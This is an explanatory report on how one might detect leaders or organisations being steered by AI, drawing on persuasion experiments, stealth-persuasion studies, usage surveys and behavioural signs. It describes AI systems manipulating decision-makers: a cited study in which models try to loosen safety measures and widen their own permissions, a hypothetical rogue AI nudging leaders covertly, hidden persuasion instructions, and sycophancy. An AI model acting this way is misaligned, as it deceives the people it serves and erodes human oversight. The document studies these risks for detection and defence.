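# Detecting when leaders and organisations are steered by AI: behavioural signs and their reliability

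## What would it mean for a leader or an organisation to be captured by AI influence?

A leader or organisation would be captured by AI influence if their decisions followed an AI system's outputs and were no longer guided by their own aims and judgement. Interest in this possibility has grown because politicians and their staff now use chatbots for advice, drafting and analysis, and some researchers expect future systems to be far better than people at changing minds. Nobody has confirmed a case, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from experiments on persuasion, studies of how people use chatbots, methods for detecting machine-written text, and older attempts to infer hidden states, such as lying, from behaviour.

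Most of the concern is about leaders because they are efficient targets. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, consider a "rogue" AI, one that pursues its own goals against human interests. Until robots are as capable and common as people, such a system would need humans to act for it in the physical world. In a government or company with a steep hierarchy, it would only need to influence the people at the top, who influence everyone below. Their example is a dictator who furthers the AI's goals in exchange for technological or political advantages.

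This argument is about incentives and has no observed case behind it. It applies equally well to a company or foreign state that wants to steer a government through a chatbot. Its strength depends on how much a leader's change of mind changes what the government does. A prime minister in a coalition, for example, can change her mind and still lose the vote. Bengio and colleagues apply the argument above all to places where power is concentrated, and suggest that autocracies are more exposed because they lack certain checks.

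They also see a risk for the AI, since some people are hard to persuade and a failed attempt could reveal part of its plan. A careful system might therefore build trust first, then nudge a person only when they are already choosing between two actions. This would be hard to detect, because an observer would see only a close decision going one way.

### The terms, applied to one minister

Suppose an energy minister asks a chatbot every morning about the papers on her desk. This month she must decide whether new data centres should jump the queue for connections to the electricity grid, a decision in which AI companies have a stake.

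| Term | Meaning | In the minister's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Influence | Any effect of an AI system on what a person or organisation believes, values or does, good or bad | The chatbot corrects her figure for spare grid capacity |
| Persuasion | Changing someone's mind by giving them reasons or information they can weigh | It sets out the case for the data centres, costs included, and she comes round |
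| Manipulation | Changing someone's mind or conduct by means that bypass or exploit their judgement, often covertly | It plays on her fear of looking weak beside a rival |
| Stealth persuasion | Persuasion by an AI that argues for a position without telling the user that someone has set it to do so | Its supplier has instructed it to favour data centres, and she does not know |
| Reliance | Regular use of an AI system for a task, which may be well founded | She has it summarise every public consultation |
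| Automation bias | The tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough | She stops opening the annexes |
| Sycophancy | An AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear | She hints that she likes the scheme, and it praises the scheme |
| Capture | A lasting state in which decisions follow an AI system's outputs and no longer answer to the person's or organisation's own aims and judgement | Month after month she does what it recommends, even where her own goals or new evidence point elsewhere |

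The definition of capture has two conditions. The first is that a leader's decision would have been different if the chatbot's answer had been different. The second is that her decision would have stayed the same if her own aims or the evidence had been different but the chatbot's answer had not. Reliance can meet the first condition without the second. A minister who trusts a good forecasting tool will change her plans when the forecast changes, which is fine as long as a run of bad forecasts would make her drop the tool. Both conditions are hard for an observer to check because they concern things that did not happen.

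Influence must also be lasting to count as capture. Burtell and Woodside (2023), drawing on older psychological research, note in *Artificial Influence* that people can seem persuaded without any persistent change in what they do. One odd decision after a long session with a chatbot would be influence, and possibly manipulation, but not enough to count as capture.

Writers on AI influence use "persuasion" and "manipulation" in different ways. Burtell and Woodside define AI persuasion as any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, and they deliberately do not require intent. Bengio and colleagues use the term to include the ability to change people's minds even against their own interests. Both definitions cover a lot of manipulation, so a result about "persuasion" in this literature may not show whether people were weighing reasons. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025)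 comes closer to the narrow sense of manipulation in its concern with influence that undermines autonomous rational choice. Defining this distinction is easier than establishing whether anyone can apply it in practice.

A ministry could be captured even if nobody in it is. If one system summarises the consultation, drafts the options and then checks the draft, any bias it has reaches the minister even if she never uses a chatbot. AI can already reach leaders indirectly through their staff. In November 2026 a photograph showed an aide to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking ChatGPT how to make a speech "a little more emotive". *No 10 says PM writes 'most of his own speeches'* (Lloyd, 2026) reports Downing Street's reply that Burnham writes most of them himself. The request was about tone and did not amount to a change of policy, but it reached the leader's words through someone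 else's account, so watching the leader's own habits would have missed it.

### Where the steering could come from

Say the minister approves the scheme. Quite different histories could lie behind the same signature.

Perhaps the company that runs the chatbot tuned it to favour data centres. Burtell and Woodside imagine a mild commercial version of this, in which a chatbot companion suggests a restaurant that has paid for "airtime", and a political version, in which the companion casts doubt on a candidate while chatting about a televised debate. They worry that human beliefs could come to depend on the very small group of people who administer such systems. Because somebody ordered it, this kind of steering should leave evidence, such as an instruction to the model, a training record or a contract, and some employees should know about it. The chatbot should also favour the same side with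 most users who raise the topic, unless the company targeted particular people.

An outsider without access to the company could still compare its model with others. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, Bryson (2026), who studies AI governance, describes a similar habit of trying several independent models when an answer does not come easily, preferably models from different countries and built on different bodies of knowledge. For the minister, this check could miss a bias that the models share, because every supplier of AI gains from more data centres and their chatbots could all lean the same way.

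Another possibility is that the system pursues an aim that nobody gave it. In *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues at Amazon (2026) describe "leadership manipulation", in which a model identifies key decision-makers and tries to get them to loosen safety measures or widen its own permissions. The signs they list are that the model adapts its persuasion to the user's apparent role or authority, presents safety measures to decision-makers as needlessly restrictive, and gives different people different information. A related behaviour, "information control", relies on selection and emphasis rather than outright falsehood. In the minister's office, the chatbot might describe the safety review to her as red tape while assuring the safety regulator that it fully supports the review. There would be no instruction on file, so the best evidence would be the mismatch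 between the two conversations, which somebody would have to compare.

Kumarage and colleagues then tested eleven models with public weights on 1,052 invented scenarios. Another AI model scored each answer, and the reasoning the tested model wrote before it, against a checklist made for that scenario. A scenario counted as a detection if the model triggered more than 30% of the checklist by weight. In the scenarios about influencing decision-makers, detection rates ranged from 18.4% for the best model to 84.9% for the worst. These two models are successive generations of the GLM family, and the newer one did better. The researchers could not tell whether it was better behaved or better at recognising a test.

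These high numbers warrant less alarm than they might cause, because the team wrote the scenarios to draw out this behaviour, each was a single exchange, and no real official was involved. The team also acknowledges that observing a model's behaviour cannot establish whether it acted strategically or followed patterns it had learned in training. The study shows that models will produce text that looks like the steering of leaders when a situation encourages it, but it does not measure how often this happens in a real minister's office.

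Capture can also happen without anyone intending it. The best-known example is Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google asked in 2022 to check whether its conversational model LaMDA used discriminatory language. Over many conversations, Lemoine became convinced that the model was sentient, and he went public after Google put him on leave. According to Burtell and Woodside, Google did not want LaMDA to persuade anyone of this. With a minister, the causes would be more ordinary: the model's sycophancy, the minister's automation bias, and habit. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) adds that people commonly defer to perceived experts, and predicts that many will defer blindly to assistants they believe are cleverer than they are. This prediction seems reasonable, but it is based on a known bias, not on measurements of deference to AI.

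Unintended steering would be the hardest kind to detect, because nobody ordered it and it has no common direction. A flattering system pushes each user further the way that user already leaned. Kumarage and colleagues list signs of sycophancy that a chat log could show, such as echoing the user's opinions or abandoning a correct statement after the user objects. Other signs would appear in the minister's own conduct, such as no longer opening annexes or consulting advisers. Her decisions might still look entirely in character. This can be capture under the definition above, even though the system is following her lead, once her decisions follow its praise and neither new evidence nor her own second thoughts can change them.

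### Leaders who say they use chatbots

In August 2025 Ulf Kristersson, Sweden's prime minister, told the business newspaper Dagens Industri that he used AI tools "quite often", if only for a second opinion. *AI in government?* (Thanh Danh, 2025) quotes examples of his questions, such as what others have done and "should we think the complete opposite?" PC Gamer reported that the tools included ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat. It also included a warning from the AI researcher Virginia Dignum that overconfidence in such a system grows as people rely on it more.

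If Kristersson's account is accurate, he was describing a fairly healthy form of reliance, since someone who asks whether to think the opposite is still testing his own view. We can't tell from his admission whether an answer ever changed a decision, and it is hard to see what a prime minister could say in an interview that would settle this.

In October 2026, South Korean President Lee Jae Myung wanted the heads of two investigative bodies to attend cabinet meetings, which such officials did not customarily do. The opposition objected that this would compromise their independence. Lee replied with a post on X headed "I asked Gemini", sharing a response from Google's chatbot according to which the objection contradicted the law on government organisation. *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) reports that several opposition politicians then put their own questions to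 Gemini and published answers that went against the president. One of them, Na Kyung-won, accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". Another asked why the country should not simply replace the president with Gemini.

President Lee most likely already held his view and used the chatbot to support it, although a head of state citing a chatbot as authority for a decision can look like a sign of capture. He had been calling for the officials to attend since January. According to 박 (2026), in *靑 “대통령, AI에 국정 기대는 것 아냐”*, a Korean-language newspaper report, his office insisted that the argument did not come from the AI and that he had made it publicly at a cabinet meeting on 13 October, about a week before the post. The office has every reason to say so, but others can check what he said publicly at the meeting.

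The contrary answers fit that reading, since they suggest that the questioner was steering the chatbot, but they do not quite prove it. Chatbots can give different responses even to identical questions. Han (2026), in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*, attributes this point to two researchers writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Even a president who steers a chatbot towards the answer he wanted may come away more certain than before.

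Other politicians disclose less. Han reports that Donald Trump told journalists in September 2026 that he uses AI and, when they asked how, replied, "Well, I don't want to tell you that." Senator Tommy Tuberville, by contrast, has said that he consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* that undisclosed AI writing has risen steadily in British and Swedish parliamentary documents since 2022. So the leaders whose AI habits are public are a self-selected group, and probably not the ones a monitor would most want to know about.

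### What an indicator is, and why none has passed a test

An indicator is an observable sign used as evidence of a state that can't be observed directly. Citing a chatbot in public is one possible indicator of capture. A few standard measures describe how good an indicator is, and an email spam filter can illustrate all of them.

Suppose a spam filter checks 100 emails, 40 of which are spam. The base rate of spam is 40%. If the filter catches 36 of the 40, its sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, is 90%. If it also flags 3 of the 60 genuine emails, its false-positive rate is 5%. Of the 39 emails it flags, 36 are spam, so its positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, is about 92%. This is the number to use when deciding whether to believe a flag, and it falls steeply when the thing being detected is rare.

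All of this is possible because a person can open the emails and see which are spam. No one has a comparable set of leaders known to be captured, so no one can say what share of them an indicator would flag. The base rate is also unknown, and may be zero. False positives are easier to test for, because a politician who left office before chatbots existed cannot have been steered by one while in office. An indicator that flags such people is picking up something else. This check is worth running before applying any indicator to a serving minister. Suvanto and colleagues note that even a wrongful accusation of using AI to write can damage a reputation, and wrongly accusing someone of being under an AI's control would surely do more damage.

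When a Korean journalist asked Bryson how to tell whether a president using an AI assistant is still in control, she replied that there is "no simple way to surveil for good use" and emphasised the network of people and institutions that hold a leader to account. She may be right, but researchers can produce a weak substitute for the missing cases by setting a chatbot to push a view on volunteers. They then know which volunteers it pushed and can measure how far those volunteers' views moved.

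## How strongly can AI systems move people's views and decisions?

A single text conversation with an AI that argues for a position can shift people's views more than expert human persuaders can, although most of the shift fades within months. An AI that subtly argues its case during everyday use has far less effect. Both findings come from large experiments in 2026, and they suggest how big a change an observer would have to notice in a leader.

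### One persuasive conversation

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people whose minds the persuaders tried to change. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then talked for about 14 minutes to either a human or a leading AI model, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

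The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points towards their side compared with the control group, while professional canvassers moved them 6.9 points and random crowd workers 4.7. The AI models beat the elite debaters by 4.6 points. Among participants who began opposed to a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

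To narrow the gap, the researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. On a like-for-like estimate, this reduced the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1. The researchers also slowed the AI down, so that it sent about 55 words after a minute and a half instead of 294 words almost at once. Its lead over the coached debaters then disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The slowed AI was still as persuasive as coached champions, but the result suggests that its advantage came from the volume of its argument.

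The content of the conversations fits this explanation. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants were bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Asking a leader whether her chatbot has misled her would therefore probably reveal little.

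In the fourth experiment, participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, or to canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Giving away part of a pound is a much smaller decision than those a minister makes, but the result is consistent with earlier work by much of the same team. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI conversations also influenced political behaviour such as signing petitions, and that effects on attitudes and on actions need not go together. AI could therefore change what a leader signs without changing her stated opinions.

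Most of these effects wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, no effect was detectable after about four and a half months. Capture requires a lasting effect, which a single conversation evidently does not have on most people.

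### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

People in these experiments had agreed to discuss a political question. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what a biased chatbot could do in conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot service, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and paid them to use it for four weeks on tasks such as planning trips. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups.

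For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached. The instruction was to raise the subject briefly, at most once per conversation, and only where it fitted naturally. The other two groups used the same chatbot without the instruction. At the end, one of these groups (632 people) had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

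The hidden instruction moved views by 0.05 points on a five-point scale (0.034 standard deviations) in the intended direction. The one open conversation moved them by 0.49 points (0.36 standard deviations). The researchers estimated that, in a vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, the hidden instruction would shift the result by about 1 percentage point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the open conversation would shift it by 21 percentage points.

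Even the 0.034 estimate has a confidence interval running from just below zero to 0.069, so the true effect could be zero or about twice the estimate.

The chatbot often had no opportunity to persuade people. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even though Velez and colleagues had picked a topic close to everyday worries about money and work. After five weeks, when only a third of the group had seen a mention, they added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to create more openings. A company trying to persuade its users this way would face the same problem, without weekly payments to help.

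Participants whose chatbot had a hidden instruction to persuade them were slightly more likely than those whose chatbot had none to agree that the service was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and that it felt biased (by 0.12). They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they trusted it about as much and sent about as many messages. After the openly persuasive conversation, the same two ratings rose by 1.55 and 1.28 standard deviations, so people noticed stealth persuasion far less than overt persuasion.

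### Why the two results are compatible

Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of persuasive conversations that took place, while Velez and colleagues also counted the occasions when no such conversation took place. The open conversation tested by Velez and colleagues links the two results, because it produced a large effect in the same sample and on the same subject as their tiny effect.

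The tenfold difference can be split into two parts. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 among the people the message reached, so the rarity of openings to raise the topic explains a factor of about two. The remaining factor of about five must come mostly from the message itself. A typical stealth conversation had 54 words about basic income, against 212 in the open chat. If persuasion depends on how many claims a person receives, a passing remark should have very little effect.

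The effect probably faded over time, which would explain some of the rest. Among people whose conversations gave the chatbot an opening to deliver the message within 24 hours of the final survey, the effect on those the message reached was about 0.14. Membership in this group depended on how people used the chatbot, so the figure is only suggestive.

### How leaders differ from these participants

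The chatbot in the stealth experiment had few chances to influence users, because only 1.8% of conversations on the service were about economic problems and 0.7% were about the war in Iran. This limit would hardly apply to a minister. The energy minister from the earlier example asks her chatbot about government papers every morning, so her own questions would give a chatbot biased on data centres chances to influence her all week.

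A smaller test by Velez and colleagues comes closer to the situation of a leader who keeps raising the subject on which her chatbot is biased. Before the main experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had a hidden instruction either to argue that social media benefits mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved views by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the 0.034 from the basic-income instruction and about half the effect of the open conversation. The shift fell to 0.10 after three weeks and was indistinguishable from zero after nine. The researchers did not preregister this test, and it concerned a different subject, but 0.17 is probably still a better starting guess for such a leader than 0.034.

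It is unknown whether such effects would build up over months of use. Weekly measurements in the main experiment showed no clear growth. People whose habits gave the AI the most openings to persuade them had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but they were swayed no further. That was a difference between roughly two conversations and one, though, so we can infer little from it about the effect of two hundred.

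Leaders may not be heavy users of AI. Northwestern University's *Federal judges report broad adoption of AI tools* (2026) describes a December 2025 survey sent to 502 American federal judges, of whom 112 responded. According to Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026), over 60% of respondents had used an AI tool for their work at least once, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* reports that fewer than 5% of the users relied on it mainly to inform or make decisions. Judges are only one kind of office-holder, and those who responded may differ from those who did not. Heavy use also seems to matter less than expected. In the stealth experiment, the effect was larger among the heaviest users and among people who trusted the service, but most of these differences were too small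 to distinguish from chance.

There is little evidence that leaders' firmer views protect them from AI persuasion. Strength of opinion made no visible difference to the effect of stealth persuasion. The open conversation moved people with stronger views somewhat less, but only in some versions of the analysis. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was still more persuasive than humans among participants who knew more about the issue, though by a smaller margin (5.4 points against 7.0). Leaders also have firm views mainly on the issues that made their careers, and they have to decide many others. An energy minister, for example, may never have thought about the queue for grid connections before having to decide on it.

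Human advisers are a more plausible protection. The human persuaders in these experiments were strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, and an adviser whom the minister has trusted for ten years might do much better against an AI than a debating champion did. Advisers protect less if they have all consulted the same chatbot. Staff can also warn the minister about AI persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026) found in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* that a general warning helped protect participants who saw it before a model tried to change their views. A minister's security briefing could easily include a similar warning.

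### Managers, cadets and judges

*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, Harvard Business Review, 2025) describes an experiment in which nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia, then either consulted ChatGPT or talked to their peers. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts became less accurate. Peer discussion made forecasts more cautious and more accurate.

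The optimism may have come from the model. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models extrapolate too much from recent trends when forecasting share returns. The models' forecasts are too optimistic and their ranges of uncertainty too narrow, which closely matches what happened to the managers. Parra-Moyano and colleagues also suggest that the managers deferred to the tool as an authority, and that the peer groups were cautious in a way that ChatGPT is not. If the managers did absorb the model's errors, it influenced them without any hidden instruction. One share-price forecast is a narrow test, but the result counts against the idea that senior people ignore what a chatbot tells them.

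Numerical forecasts may be especially easy to move. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made a forecast about a municipal task, then revised it after receiving recommendations they believed came from two AI systems. On average, their final answers gave about one-third of the weight to their first forecast and two-thirds to the recommendations. Someone who started at 100 and heard 130 from both systems would end at about 120. Giving advice that much weight is sensible if it is good, but bad advice given the same weight would distort the forecast.

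Training may help people resist wrong advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 West Point cadets to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After each answer, an AI or a human analyst offered a recommendation, which was sometimes wrong. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9% for members of the public of similar age and education. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

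Both groups also rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, so a leader's staff might worry as much about her ignoring good advice as about her following bad advice. One weakness of the comparison is that the public sample dates from 2022, while the cadets took part in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. Identifying an aircraft by the shape of its wings also differs greatly from weighing a policy, because the person can check the answer by looking at the picture.

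Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) ran the largest experiment on serving officials, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow*. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial court judges in Pakistan to three groups. The first received an AI legal assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, the second received JudgeGPT and only a general course on technology and law, and the control group received only the general course. Judges given JudgeGPT became about 0.38 standard deviations more supportive of using AI in their work. Their written opinions also contained more text that a detector classified as AI-generated, although the estimate for the group trained to use JudgeGPT was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

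Language models tend to be socially progressive, so the researchers checked whether the judges' written opinions had changed in how they treated women and religion. They found little sign of a change, but they caution that this does not rule out every kind of bias in the decisions. The judges did come to like the tool and use it more. If enthusiasm for AI often grows with ordinary reliance, it would be a poor indicator of capture.

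### How large a group a monitor would need

Suppose a monitor could compare ministers whose chatbots someone had secretly biased with ministers whose chatbots were unaltered. How many ministers would each group need for the difference in their average views to be distinguishable from chance?

The number of people needed to detect a shift depends on its size, d, in standard deviations. With n people in each of two groups, the difference between the group averages varies by chance with a standard error of √(2/n). To be significant at the usual 5% level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of reaching significance (80% "power"), the true shift must be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, or 2.80 in all. Setting d equal to 2.80 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives about 15.7/d² people per group.

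The table applies this formula to three effects that Velez and colleagues measured. The last column is for a different task, picking out influenced individuals. Its figures rest on three assumptions: views follow a bell curve, everyone in the influenced group shifts by the same amount, and the monitor flags anyone whose view is further towards the side being argued for than the views of 95% of uninfluenced people.

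| Type of influence | Shift (d) | People needed per group | Sensitivity at a 5% false-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One open persuasive conversation | 0.36 | about 121 | 10% |
| Hidden instruction on a subject participants had to discuss | 0.168 | about 560 | 7% |
| Hidden instruction on a subject that came up by chance | 0.034 | about 13,600 | 5.4% |

Any cabinet is too small for this comparison, which needs 27,000 people, or 242 to detect an open conversation. The formula is more useful to a company or regulator with data on many thousands of users, but they could more easily have an auditor examine the chatbot's answers directly, since a hidden instruction changes those too.

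A study needs considerably fewer people if their earlier views are known. Velez and colleagues had 1,154 people in the stealth group and 1,412 in the comparison groups at the end. A plain comparison of groups that size would give a standard error of about 0.04. They reduced it to 0.018 by adjusting for several facts about each participant, above all six earlier measurements of views on basic income. Because the number of people needed depends on the square of the standard error, the same adjustment would cut 13,600 per group to about 2,800. The measurements must come from before the influence began, so a monitor who starts watching a minister after she has used a chatbot for two years can no longer collect them.

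A monitor could also measure whether people feel that a service is trying to persuade them. Participants' sense of this moved by 0.13 standard deviations, nearly four times as much as their opinions did. By the same formula, about 960 people per group would be enough to detect that change. A ministry that regularly asked its staff whether their AI tools felt pushy or biased might therefore learn of a problem sooner than one that tracked their opinions. However, these participants had agreed to a study that might expose them to persuasive material, and officials who don't expect any could be less alert.

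Comparing averages would miss sycophancy almost completely, because flattering advice pushes different people in different directions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, the model framed its advice in favour of whatever each person was already inclined to do. A monitor would have to look for views spreading apart, which usually takes more data than detecting a shift in the average.

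Detecting a shift in one person is much harder. A average shift of 0.05 points on the three-question, five-point scale is equivalent to about one person in seven moving one step on one question while everyone else stays the same. No individual's score could change by so little. If a monitor had earlier measurements as good as those in the stealth experiment and accepted a 5% false-positive rate, they would catch roughly 20% of people after an open persuasive conversation. They would catch about 6% of those whose chatbots carried the hidden instruction, barely more than the 5% they would catch by flagging people at random. Measuring the same leader many times would reduce the noise from her mood or the wording of a question, but not the variation from real changes of mind caused by new evidence, a lobbyist or a quarrel in cabinet.

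Even a shift in views that a chatbot caused may be harmless. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), 4,088 Americans discussed policy questions with language models, and the changes in their views tended to resemble those in deliberative polls, where citizens study an issue and discuss it. If an energy minister changes her mind about data centres after a month of using a chatbot, observers cannot tell from the size of the change alone whether she was steered or learned something.

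## Which signs in a person's behaviour might show that an AI is steering them?

Six behaviours could suggest that an AI is steering someone. The person might change position soon after using it, send its drafts unchanged, defer to it as an authority, consult fewer people, become distressed when it is unavailable, or argue for the AI's interests. All six also have ordinary causes, as the table shows for the energy minister.

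| Sign | How steering could produce it | An innocent cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She changes position soon after an AI session | The system's arguments, or its choice of facts, reach her before anyone else's | She consulted it because the decision was due that week |
| She sends AI drafts unaltered | She has stopped checking, so the system's position goes out under her name | The letter is routine and the draft is good |
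| She defers to the AI as an authority | She believes it knows better and no longer tests its answers | It has a good record on that kind of question |
| She consults fewer human advisers | An agreeable system makes people seem slow and quarrelsome | A budget cut, a reshuffle or a need for secrecy |
| She is distressed when she loses access | She can no longer reach a decision without it | She has a deadline and has lost a useful tool |
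| She argues for the system's own interests | It has convinced her that it deserves protection or wider powers | She holds a sincere view about AI, or wants the investment |

### What 1.5 million conversations with Claude show

Most of the evidence on how common such behaviour is comes from one study of ordinary users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave a person "situationally disempowered", meaning that the person has inaccurate beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acts against their values.

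In one of their examples, someone who values a forest is short of time, so she asks an AI to draft a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates her position and she submits it anyway, her beliefs and values haven't changed, but her action no longer reflects them. The same could easily happen in a ministry.

The researchers rated each conversation for three kinds of distortion, in beliefs, values and actions. They also rated four "amplifying factors", conditions that are not harmful in themselves but might make distortion more likely. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

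| Pattern | What a severe case looks like | Severe cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability (amplifying) | The user is in an acute crisis | 1 in 300 |
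| Attachment (amplifying) | The user's sense of who they are depends on Claude | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance or dependency (amplifying) | The user says they cannot get through the day without Claude | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection (amplifying) | The user submits to Claude as a supreme authority | 1 in 3,900 |

Mild distortion was much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. Personal subjects carried the most risk, with moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Anthropic's figure for legal and government subjects is about 3%, but many of those conversations were probably about the users' own legal troubles, so it should not be read as a rate for officials.

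Users usually asked for the answers they got, with questions such as "am I wrong?" and "what should I do?", and rarely objected to them. Reality distortion most often came from sycophancy, with Claude endorsing a belief the user already held. Anthropic describes this as people giving up their own judgement and Claude going along with it, and found no sign that Claude pushed them in a particular direction. The study is therefore mainly about unintended capture, and contains little evidence about how people behave when a company or an AI deliberately steers them.

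### Why the study measures potential for harm

Only AI models read the 1.5 million conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining 110,233 on each of the seven patterns as none, mild, moderate or severe.

To validate these ratings, one human labeller rated 50 other conversations on all seven patterns, giving 350 ratings to compare with Opus's. Opus gave the same rating in 74% of cases and was within one level in 96%. The 96% figure is less impressive than it looks because, on a four-level scale, a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of the human on everything except the severe cases.

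Fifty conversations are also far too few to measure a rare error. If the model wrongly rated 1 in every 2,000 conversations as severe reality distortion, the test would almost certainly have missed it, yet such errors would account for about two-thirds of the cases behind the 1 in 1,300 figure. The small model also missed some cases. In a separate check on 5,000 conversations, it discarded about 12% of those that the full system would have rated moderate or severe on at least one pattern. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise, and the rates are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

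Even perfect ratings would measure only the potential for harm, because the researchers saw single conversations, not the user's deeper values or what the user did next. They compare this to a visit to the doctor. A doctor controls a patient's access to medicines and shapes how the patient understands the illness. That power makes harm possible, but whether any harm follows depends on how the doctor uses it.

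They did search for traces of actual harm, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief. They found signs of harmful reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100) and of harmful action distortion in 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600), but none of harmful value judgement distortion. The true rates are probably higher, since someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never go back and say so. The classifiers for actual harm were also less well checked, because the team had only a handful of real examples to adjust them with.

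Users' own ratings were a poor guide to harm. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion had above-average approval. Approval was below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, but above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them. A minister's satisfaction with her chatbot therefore doesn't show that it isn't steering her. Participants in the stealth experiment also barely noticed a hidden attempt to persuade them.

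In the same sample, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the rise came from changes in the models, in the users, or in which users left ratings.

### Changes of position and unaltered drafts

A change of position soon after an AI session is probably the weakest of the six signs, because people tend to consult a chatbot about a decision just before they have to make it. Changes of mind would cluster after AI sessions even if the sessions had no effect.

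Talking to people can change minds as quickly as consulting an AI. In an experiment by Parra-Moyano and colleagues, executives forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Those who consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts by about $5.11 on average, while those who talked to their peers lowered theirs by about $2.20, according to Dataconomy's *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (2025). A monitor who flagged everyone whose forecast changed after a consultation would have flagged many people in both groups. The averages moved in opposite directions, but a monitor could only use that difference by comparing the groups.

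A stronger sign would be a minister's position changing back and forth with the chatbot's answers. Suppose she favours the data centres after one answer and opposes them after another, while the evidence and her advisers' views stay the same. That would be good evidence that the answers were driving her decisions, though a colleague would need to know what the answers were.

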